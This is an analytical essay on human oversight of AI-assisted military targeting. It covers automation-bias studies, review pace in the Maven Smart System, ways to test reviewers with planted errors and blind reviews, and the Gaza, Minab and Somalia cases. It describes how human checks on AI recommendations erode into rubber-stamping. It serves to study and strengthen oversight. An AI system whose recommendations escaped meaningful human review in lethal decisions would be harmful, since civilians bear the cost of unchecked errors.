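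In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who saw the uncertainty in a forecast felt less sure of their decisions, but their confidence was not significantly related to their performance. A headquarters would learn little about whether officers approve the right targets by asking how confident a new screen makes them.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

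Another remedy is to hide the recommendation until the operator has made a judgement. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. According to *AI Watchdog*, such steps have reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. An analyst who has already written "probably a council office" can compare that judgement with the software's label. Investigators could also use a record of both answers to see how often the software changed people's minds.

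But the method does not always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods all failed to reduce bias. They were least effective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. The drone experiment also raises doubts, because participants chose an answer before they received the robot's, and most still changed it when the two differed. A first judgement probably protects people best when they have evidence to base it on.

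Software could also give no recommendation and instead help the operator test several explanations of the evidence, as in Benk and Miller's exploration group. For the suspected command post, the screen might show the evidence for "headquarters", the evidence for "council office", and which new photograph would distinguish between them. The exploration group's threshold did not differ significantly from that of people with no AI. This does not establish that the method beats a plain recommendation, because the published comparison is with the no-AI group.

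Participants who explored the evidence also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation. At those speeds, 100 cases would take about 81 minutes instead of 48. A commander may want the slower method only for targets near civilians or with conflicting evidence.

A recommendation may also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In one experiment with 853 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. This matters for targeting because "I don't know" is often what leads an officer to ask for another photograph or wait an hour.

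When money was at stake, the figure with advice rose to only 7%. The money also made people with advice more accurate, because they became more willing to override it. An officer deciding whether to kill people faces far higher stakes than a participant hoping for a bonus, and may be more willing to admit doubt if the target board has a way to record it.

### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

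The percentages from these experiments cannot predict how often a targeting officer will approve a wrong recommendation. The experimental tasks involved aircraft silhouettes, remembered symbols and word puzzles, and each had one right answer that the researchers knew. A targeting file may combine old photographs, an informant's remark and a legal question, and the right answer may remain unknown even after the strike.

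Real software should also be wrong less often than the advice in most of these studies, which could make its mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has less reason to examine the next one. A better model could therefore make fewer wrong recommendations while people accept a larger share of them. If wrong recommendations fell from 100 in 1,000 to 20, and the share people accepted rose from 8% to 25%, wrong approvals would still fall from 8 to 5.

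The participants also judged only the options the researchers gave them. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) worries about the earlier step, in which AI determines which options reach a commander. The main experiments leave a serious gap here, because none measured the effect of a detector missing options or a pairing tool removing them.

Targeting also involves several people, who may correct one another or each rely on the others' checks. Kahn and colleagues add that orders can produce the same result as automation bias. If a procedure requires staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, an officer who doesn't overestimate the system may still follow a bad recommendation out of obedience. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams and with officers later in their careers.

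A screen's layout can probably change how much evidence targeteers require without changing their accuracy, because the theory behind this finding doesn't depend on word puzzles. The size of the shift is unknown for targeteers. An armed force could measure it in an exercise by mixing cases with known answers into the ordinary ones, a few with wrong recommendations and a few with real targets that the software had missed. It could give half the staff the usual screen and the other half one that hides the recommendation at first, then compare hits, false alarms and requests for more evidence.

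## Pace, staffing and settings: how much checking an approval contains

How closely an officer can check a target depends partly on how many other targets arrive in the same hour and how many colleagues share the work. The most quoted staffing figures are about 20 people in an MSS targeting cell, compared with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They come from Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed MSS.

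### What the exercises compared

The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army and its contractors built the system. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise. The study did not focus on how well MSS performed, and the comparison takes up a single paragraph.

The 2003 cell dealt with time-critical targets, which staff must strike quickly or lose, and many people consider it the most efficient in American military history. Probasco writes that the corps could match the cell's "performance" but doesn't define the word. She reports that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, so the measure was probably speed or volume.

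The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs. The 20 people worked in the cell itself, whereas the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, some of whom may have worked elsewhere. A comparable count for the exercises would also include the people who labelled training images and maintained the algorithms, and the field engineers who sat beside the soldiers. At least 21 companies, and possibly as many as 70, worked on the system. Counting these people, the saving in labour would still be large, but probably less than a hundredfold.

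The conditions also differed. Scarlet Dragon began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was targeting a real enemy among civilians. A live-fire exercise can't measure civilian harm because no civilians live in the practice targets. The organisers know which targets are correct, so they can measure accuracy, but Probasco's comparison includes no error rate.

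Later writers have drawn more from the result than it supports. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* uses it as the benchmark in suggesting that similar software could speed up ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air sorties, which now takes 72 hours, while keeping quality and human judgement. CSIS claims that speed does not weaken judgement, based partly on the step in which people validate the software's labels, but that step shows only that they can check a label. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

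If the comparison is even roughly right, though, a shortage of staff is a poor excuse for weak checking. A headquarters could add a second team of 20 just to look for mistakes, and the total of 40 would still be 2% of the 2003 figure of 2,000.

### Seconds per target

According to Army Times, the Army's goal is for MSS to help a commander process 1,000 decisions an hour. If one commander made every decision himself, he would have an average of 3.6 seconds for each.

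Sharing the work among 20 people still leaves little time for each decision. Together they have 72,000 seconds in an hour, or 72 seconds for each of 1,000 decisions. If an analyst, a targeteer, a legal adviser and a commander must each review every target, each has an average of 18 seconds per target. With 2,000 people, the same pace would allow two hours of human work per decision.

According to unconfirmed figures, one officer approves about 30 targets an hour without Maven and 80 with it. At those rates, the average time per target falls from 120 seconds to 45. In 45 seconds an officer can look at an image, read a short summary and check the no-strike list, but doesn't have time to open four intelligence reports and find out whether they all rely on the same old photograph.

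An average approval time can hide a sensible division of effort. An officer might spend 20 seconds on each of 70 tanks in open country and 3 minutes and 40 seconds on each of ten doubtful buildings, and average 45 seconds. The average also leaves out work done before the officer sees the target. A quick approval of a file that two analysts spent a day building rests on much more checking than a quick approval of a new detection.

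Officers could also spend the saved time on checking. An officer who takes 45 seconds per target could get through the old hourly workload of 30 in 22.5 minutes. That leaves 37.5 minutes of the hour, enough for an extra 7.5 minutes on each of the five most doubtful targets.

The corps' wartime work was much slower than its goal. When it was helping Ukraine in 2022, it passed on about 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest, according to Kraus. Averaged over 24 hours, that is about one every 20 minutes and one every five and a half minutes, respectively. Targets rarely arrive evenly, and the Ukrainians made the final decision to fire, so these figures can't be used to work out how long anyone spent on a case. But they show that a staff can use Maven without working at 80 approvals an hour.

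### "Accept, accept, accept"

Manson describes an army artillery targeteer who distrusted the software at first but then came round to it. As potential targets appeared on his screen, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little information about why the software had flagged them, according to GZERO Media.

It's one man's experience, and the story doesn't show that he accepted a wrong target. If his screen showed tanks in an open field, quick agreement may have been reasonable. His clicks may also have confirmed detections for others to examine rather than authorised strikes. It's more worrying that he had little idea why the software had picked these objects, so however much time he had, he could check a proposal only against what he could see for himself.

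His change of attitude could equally be a success or a failure. He may accept more proposals because he has watched the software get hundreds of them right, or he may have stopped checking because that made the work easier. His clicks would look the same in either case.

Fewer colleagues may now be in a position to correct him. Manson told Hendrix that the people building MSS counted six points in their decision loop that involved a human. Computers were replacing the human at three of those points, and the human was becoming a supervisor at one. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers may have changed.

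Suppose each human check catches 30% of the errors that reach it, and the checks are independent. Of 100 wrong targets, about 12 would get past six checks and about 34 would get past three. To match the original six, the three remaining people would each have to catch about 51%. Human checks are rarely independent, so the original six probably caught fewer errors than this calculation implies. The software may also catch errors that a person would have missed. But having a person at the end of the process is not enough reason to assume that removing three others is harmless.

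### Why a high approval rate proves little

An approval rate alone does not show how carefully reviewers check proposals, although critics sometimes treat a high rate as proof of rubber-stamping and defenders can cite the refusals as proof of control. The hypothetical reviewers below each receive 1,000 proposals and approve 97% of them.

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals received | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Wrong ones approved |
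|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches some errors | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Rejects only good proposals | 100 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Rejects at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97 |
| Catches every error from better software | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The first reviewer removes 30 of the 100 mistakes. The second has the same approval rate but removes none, perhaps because he refuses targets for reasons unrelated to whether they are genuine, such as a shortage of missiles. The third does no better than chance at telling genuine targets from mistakes, while the fourth approves every genuine target and removes every mistake.

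An approval rate becomes informative once somebody knows how often the software is wrong. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and a reviewer approves 970, at least 70 of the approvals must be mistakes, because only 900 of the proposals are correct. The number of mistaken approvals could be as high as 100.

A low approval rate can also mislead. A reviewer who rejects 300 of 1,000 proposals looks strict, but if 100 of the proposals are wrong and he rejects at random, he will still approve about 70 of the wrong ones and reject about 270 good ones.

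### How to test a reviewer

The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer rejects. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The first reviewer in the table would catch about 30% of the planted errors and the second would catch none.

A planted target must never reach a weapon, so the test should be run in an exercise or a replay of old cases, unless the software can reliably block the false proposal after the reviewer's decision. A precise result also requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 6 of 20, his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If he catches 60 of 200, the range narrows to 24% to 37%. But if only one proposal in 100 is a plant, so that reviewers don't come to expect them, 200 plants require 20,000 proposals, or 250 hours of reviewing at 80 an hour. Commanders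 would probably have to pool the results of a whole shift, which would measure the headquarters' performance but not any one officer's.

In a blind second review, another officer judges a sample of the same real cases without knowing what the first one decided. Disagreements show which cases need a closer look, and the overlap between the two officers' correct rejections can be used to estimate how many wrong proposals both missed. Suppose each officer correctly rejects 30 wrong proposals, and nine of these are the same. The estimated total is 30 × 30 ÷ 9 = 100 wrong proposals. Together they have caught 51, so about 49 remain.

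Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, and it has the same weakness there. It assumes that an error caught by one officer is no more likely than other errors to be caught by the second. If both officers notice only the obvious mistakes, 25 of each officer's 30 rejections might match the other's. The estimate then drops to 36 errors, and the headquarters would believe that it had missed one error when it had missed 65. Two reviewers with different training, or with access to different sources, would give a better estimate than two who trained together.

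Time per decision is easy to collect because the software can record it automatically. An approval three seconds after an officer opens a file with four long attachments is good evidence that he didn't read them. A long interval is weaker evidence of care, because he may have been doing something else. Comparing cases is probably more useful. If an officer spends no longer on files with conflicting reports than on simple ones, he may not be noticing the conflicts.

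Recorded reasons for refusals would quickly distinguish the first two reviewers in the table. "The newest photograph is two years old" identifies a fault in the case, while "no aircraft available" concerns the weapon. Investigators could later check whether the stated fault was real.

### What is known about testing

Public accounts describe tests of Maven's software in more detail than tests of the people who use it. Probasco reports that the project hired the MORSE Corporation to test and evaluate the software continuously. Developers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback, timed to match military exercises, so failures in simulated operations showed up quickly. It is unclear whether any armed force plants errors or runs blind reviews to test the people who approve targets.

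Manson told Bateman in March 2026 that the Pentagon requires testing as it speeds up its adoption of AI, but that the public needs examples of what this internal testing involves. She also wants to know how short decision cycles have become, whether they left enough time, and whether an operator would doubt the machine or himself first. The military could publish the time per decision without revealing targets.

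The Pentagon's independent capacity for such work shrank in 2025. In May, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major military systems, to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. Press reports that year described plans to close the Pentagon's civilian-harm office and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helped commands prevent and investigate such harm.

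These cuts don't establish how many people test MSS in 2026, because the services and their contractors do much of the testing themselves. But a contractor paid to improve an algorithm, or a unit proud of its speed, has less reason than an independent office to look for mistaken approvals.

### Who controls the settings

Even a reviewer who passes every test works within limits that other people have set. Suppose a detector finds 1,000 objects, of which 200 are real military targets. The display threshold hides 700 objects, including 50 of the targets. The commander's priority list then excludes another 100 objects, including 30 low-value targets. The reviewer sees the remaining 200 objects as proposals, and 120 of them are real targets.

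A perfect reviewer would approve the 120 correct proposals and reject the other 80. But the settings had already excluded 800 of the 1,000 objects before the officer logged in, and he can't restore them from the target board. If a superior demands 150 approvals from the shift, at least 30 of them have to be wrong, however skilled the officer is, because only 120 of the proposals are correct.

Public accounts of MSS and Palantir's related products give only a partial picture of who controls such settings.

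| Setting | What it determines | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection algorithm | Which kinds of object the software can find | Contractors supply it, and users in the exercises could select algorithms or switch them off |
| Display threshold | Which detections appear | Unclear |
| Ranking weights | Which weapon comes first | Unclear |
| High-payoff target list | Which kinds of target can go on the board | The commander |
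| Required approvals | Who can stop a target | The unit's configuration, though it's unclear who sets it |
| Pace | How long each decision can take | Senior leaders, at least for the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour |

The goal of 1,000 decisions describes how many the system should be able to handle and isn't a quota for strikes. Dismissals also count, so a unit could meet the goal by rejecting most of what it sees. But superiors can easily come to expect that many decisions once they start comparing one headquarters' numbers with another's.

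An operator may not know that these settings exist. Screens in MSS vary with the user's role, so a targeteer may not see the page where an administrator sets a weight. Contractors also make choices that no operator sees. ECS Federal, which managed Maven's suppliers, used feedback from soldiers to find algorithm developers, and added and dropped companies as the work changed.

The exercises provide the best evidence that operators can sometimes challenge the software. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. In other cases, operators disabled algorithms whose accuracy had fallen. This takes more discretion than rejecting one target at a time, because switching off an algorithm stops all its future proposals.

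Those soldiers had unusual advantages. Engineers worked beside them, their commanders wanted to hear about faults, and delays during an exercise did little harm. Few of today's MSS users are likely to have a developer working beside them. They would also notice a rise in false alerts much more readily than a rise in misses.

### The case for central settings

There are good reasons not to let every operator choose the settings. If each officer picks his own threshold, the night shift may approve a building as a target when the day shift would have refused it on the same evidence. A family living there would have no reason to accept that difference. A single threshold makes decisions in similar cases more consistent and limits how far a tired or reckless officer can lower the standard.

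Central settings can also receive far more scrutiny than individual targets. A legal adviser who has 18 seconds to review a target could spend a week reviewing the threshold used to select it. She could test the threshold on old cases, count the errors and ask for a change that would improve thousands of later decisions. If investigators find after a strike that a weight was badly chosen, they can correct it everywhere at once, which would be much harder to do with the habits of several hundred officers.

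A mistake in a centrally chosen setting is more dangerous than a local one because it affects every headquarters that uses the setting. Investigators can review a setting only if somebody recorded who chose it, when and why. In 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Maven team managed its contracts successfully but should document its processes more thoroughly. The review covered contracts, not thresholds or weights, but a team working at Maven's speed could easily neglect records of those settings as well.

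Moving human judgement into settings has a precedent in air defence. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, points out that automated air defences complete engagements without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people set in advance. He argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight when systems operate at machine speed, and should redesign it rather than abandon it. He also argues that allied governments should agree which judgements will stay human before they fully integrate the new systems.

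His own account of British practice shows where settings stop being useful. The legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. The policy adviser has no fixed rule to apply, because a lawful strike might still split a coalition or lead local people to stop giving the force information it needs. Staff can set a maximum age for photographs in software, but they can't write a setting for how a neighbouring government will react next week. A person needs time to judge that, and an average of 45 seconds is not enough.

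Settings that are controlled centrally can still be visible to the officers who work under them. The target board could display the current threshold and weights, with the date of the last change and the name of the person who made it. Officers could be allowed to make a setting stricter for their own shift, but not looser, with a record of each change. An officer who saw that someone had lowered the threshold that morning would know to expect more false alerts and could ask for more time or another reviewer.

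## The record in Gaza, Iran and Somalia

Journalists, monitoring groups and United Nations investigators have examined three campaigns in which armed forces used targeting software: Israel's war in Gaza from October 2023, the American war with Iran in 2026, and the much longer American air campaign in Somalia. The armed forces have publicly confirmed some details and denied others. Most of what the public knows about the operators comes from anonymous officers and officials.

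### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military wrote on its website in November 2023 that its Gospel system extracts intelligence automatically and recommends targets to its analysts. The targets are buildings and other structures. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that the machine found 100 in a day, half of which Israel attacked.

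Kochavi's figure is a rare public hint of how many proposed targets a military does not strike, but it doesn't show that officers rejected the other half. They may have lacked aircraft or kept the targets for later. The website gave the system's goal as a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. This could mean that no target goes forward unless both agree, which would be a sound rule, or that the military sees an officer's disagreement as a fault to reduce.

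Lavender assesses people, and almost all public information about it is disputed. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers said Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked 37,000 people. One officer said the number depended on where the army set the threshold. Another program, Where's Daddy, alerted staff when a marked man entered his family's home.

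The most serious claims concerned how the army used the list:

- Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.
- Staff who checked a sample by hand found that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time.
- In the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

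Other outlets have repeated these figures many times. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026), for example, gives both the 37,000 and the 15 or 20. These reports don't independently confirm the figures if they all rely on the same six officers.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. Checking that a target was male could remove only the women among them, so a male teacher or shopkeeper whom Lavender had marked by mistake would pass the check. Giving an officer 20 minutes to make the same check would not change this. The officers' account is therefore as much about what the army asked reviewers to check as about how long they had.

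### The denial and the argument about rules

The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because a tool that cross-references sources can also produce a score, and both sides agree that a person took the next step. They disagree about what that person did. Logs of how long officers kept each file open and how many names they rejected would largely settle this disagreement, but Israel has not published any.

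In a footnote to their 2026 study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues call the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They argue that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite only one newspaper investigation, from 2024, and call the controversy beyond the scope of their paper, so the footnote does little to refute the early reports.

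People, not an algorithm, decided that a junior militant was worth 15 or 20 civilian lives. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians, a far higher limit than in earlier wars. Under that order, the same officers could have killed many people using paper files, though probably more slowly, because they would have had fewer names to target.

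Rules and short reviews can both be part of the explanation. A commander who accepts a 10% error rate has little reason to make officers spend an hour on each name, and may decide that 20 seconds is enough. Kahn and colleagues may be right that the commander made the important choice, even if the +972 officers are right about the 20 seconds. The reviewing officer would still have had very little to decide.

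An operator who checked the source material could sometimes catch an error. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported the account of an Israeli intelligence officer, also unnamed, who found a spreadsheet titled "finals" attached to several people's profiles. It was a list of at least 1,000 school students sitting an exam, and it was the only incriminating item in their files. The officer said he caught the mistake before anyone acted on it. He was able to because he could open the source behind the accusation, but he worried that younger officers under pressure to find targets would jump to conclusions.

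The experiments with Israeli military personnel described earlier found no sign that soldiers automatically defer to software. But the participants had no superior waiting for targets, whereas the officers who spoke to +972 said the army had told them to treat the list as good enough.

### What officials say MSS did in Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. A White House count of 8 April put the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, which together make up about 38% of the total. The White House described all the targets as legitimate, but The New York Times and other media reported visible destruction of civilian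 facilities.

Officials have confirmed that AI tools were used in the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that the tools sifted large amounts of data in seconds. Stanley, then the Pentagon's AI chief, said MSS identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action. According to Klare, commanders could also use the system to list targets by type, rank them by importance, and produce a new list within minutes of receiving damage reports.

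Reports that go further rely on unnamed sources. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* recounts a Washington Post report from March that Maven generated and prioritised targets. "Generated" could mean that an algorithm found a radar station nobody knew about, or that the software pulled a known one from a database when an officer asked for air defences. The officer's job is easier in the second case if the database is right, because people have presumably studied the site before.

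NDTV wrote in March that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day of the war, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day. The similar figures don't show that commanders accepted nearly every option, because "options" may be another word for the targets struck, or the software may have offered several options for each target. No one can calculate an acceptance rate for the war without knowing how many proposals people rejected.

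The Pentagon reported on the campaign mainly in numbers and stopped holding press conferences on the war after early May, according to The Atlantic, as relayed by 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). Members of Congress who asked to visit bases in the region, including the one in Qatar with a Central Command headquarters, were refused.

### The strike on the school in Minab

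On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 175. The local prosecutor gave the most detailed count in April, with a total of 156. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* that this included 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. Of those pupils, 73 were boys, although many reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school.

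The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* notes that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess. By 11 March, a preliminary American inquiry had attributed the deaths to a US "targeting error", according to Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, then said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

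Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The surrounding compound may have been such a base, but that doesn't explain why the missiles hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school itself was the intended point of impact, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*.

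#### How an old label survived

The fullest account of why the school was hit comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September 2026 as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. Its main sources, anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, said that small failures had accumulated.

American intelligence had identified the site as a military compound years earlier. By 2017, judging by commercial satellite images, builders had put up walls and separate entrances between the school and the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years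 before strike* reports that analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but that nobody updated the database. In February 2026 the database still listed the school as an IRGC facility.

Outdated data therefore almost certainly played a role. The officials spoke anonymously, but anyone can buy the satellite images and check them for the football pitch.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a June report in The New York Times that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with commercial images from early 2019, seven years before the strike, in which the painted walls were already visible. The military's image may have been older than reported or less clear, or it may have shown the school without anybody recognising it. If the pitch was visible, a reviewer needed only a few minutes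 and a reason to look; otherwise, the reviewer needed a new image, not more time with the old one.

#### Whether AI had a part in it

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed human error in wartime. Six months later, the officials cited by Bloomberg said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in MSS. Both statements can be right, since software can work as designed while people expect too much of it.

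| Possible role of the software | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| A vision model mistook the school for a military building | Nobody has reported this, and the false label was already in the database |
| MSS recommended the site | Officials say the site went into MSS with other candidates and emerged as a recommended first-day target, but not whether an algorithm or a person put it there |
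| Staff trusted MSS to catch bad data | Officials say some staff did |
| MSS malfunctioned | No evidence, and Palantir says none exists that its software was at fault |
| A language model summarised the case | Unknown, though Claude was in MSS at the time |

The third row is the most important for operators. According to the officials, some staff expected MSS to flag stale information and inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It did not flag the school. This looks like an error of omission, but only the officials' summary is public. The officials did not say how many staff expected this or whether the person who approved the strike was among them.

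Bloomberg found it unclear why staff had that expectation. Palantir told the reporters that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. Yet its 2023 product sheet for Target Workbench advertised warnings about ageing intelligence. Central Command may not have had that feature, or it may have been switched off, but an officer who had read the sheet or seen a sales demonstration could reasonably have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current.

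Even a working warning about the record's age might not have helped, because a routine review could have made the old record look recent. A check for contradictions would have needed the 2019 note, which was in another system. MSS draws on so many sources that an officer could easily assume it contains everything the government knows about a building.

#### Other checks that were missing

Software was one of several differences between this campaign and earlier ones. The administration also wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff used to spend hours listing proposed targets and assessing how they served the operation's aims, and MSS cut much of this work to minutes. The officials did not say that the later reviews by lawyers and commanders also shrank to minutes.

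The Pentagon had also cut several of its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. These teams map where civilians live and work and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. None of their members looked at the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because leaders had chosen not to involve them in planning. Their review had become routine, though it was never mandatory.

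At ten minutes per target, one person would need about 167 hours to review 1,000 targets, and a team of ten would need about 17. A specialist who asked what civilians did in the compound might have noticed the play markings, though the officials were unsure that the review would have been enough. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) quotes current and former officials who were more confident that the scrapped program would have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. They also said that the administration had lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of target; none of these changes required AI.

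#### What the inquiries have published

The UN mission reported in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. It found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and one that killed 22 people in Lamerd were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission could examine the site and the weapon but not the target record. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights.

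The Pentagon's own report on the Iran school strike has been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers told staff they planned to hold it until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military also delayed a related intelligence review. Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions to force the main report's release. On 22 November, 72news.ru still described the strike's causes as undisclosed.

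The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Palantir had added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and that these had already caught some anomalies. The added checks are sensible, but they also make it more tempting to assume, mistakenly, that MSS will catch any conflicting intelligence. Staff who know that MSS now looks for contradictions may look less carefully themselves, and the new functions still cannot find a note in a system that MSS cannot access.

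### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Project Maven's algorithms arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. By then, the United States had carried out raids and drone strikes there for over a decade, mainly against the armed group al-Shabaab. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time.

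On 18 November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis by Shabibi, who found that civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction. He found no evidence for the claim that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted remains classified. Without that number, researchers can compare the years before and after Maven was introduced, but not the strikes that used it with those that didn't.

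That is a serious limitation, because the rules had changed only nine months earlier. In March 2017 President Trump signed a directive designating parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. Until then, forces could generally target a suspected al-Shabaab member only if that person threatened the United States. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that under the directive, US Africa Command could kill anyone it judged to be a member and needed less coordination with other agencies before a strike.

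Looser rules on strikes could raise civilian deaths by allowing more strikes and by allowing strikes on less important people, about whom the military may know less. Suppose 20 strikes a year kill ten civilians. If looser rules raise the number of strikes to 60 and each strike is as dangerous as before, civilian deaths rise to 30. If the military also adopts a new algorithm that year, a simple count of deaths will make it look as though the software tripled them.

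The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than triple the year before, according to an archived report in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. Most of that year had passed before Maven reached Baledogle.

The number of later strikes also changed more with the president than with the software. American forces carried out 219 strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term, 51 under President Biden and 190 after Trump's return, according to Guardian figures in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. If Maven stayed in use throughout, strikes fell by more than three quarters while the software was improving, then rose again. These counts do not show whether individual strikes became safer or more dangerous. An Arab investigative network's study of American strikes in four countries, described in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in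 Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept. It also found that night strikes caused the most casualties, so a change in the timing of strikes could affect comparisons over time.

#### Problems with the counts

Estimates of civilian deaths in Somalia vary widely by source. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians in 37 incidents. The same page gives the military's own figure as five. The gap was already wide in 2020, when Airwars estimated 71 to 139 deaths and Africa Command reported two, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). A before-and-after comparison based on the military's figures would be almost meaningless, because a single admission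 could double the total.

Part of the gap comes from the standard of proof. Africa Command confirmed carrying out strikes near the town of Jamaame on 14 and 15 November 2025. Residents reported 10 to 12 civilian deaths. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* reports that the command found too little evidence to conclude that it was more likely than not responsible, and did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses.

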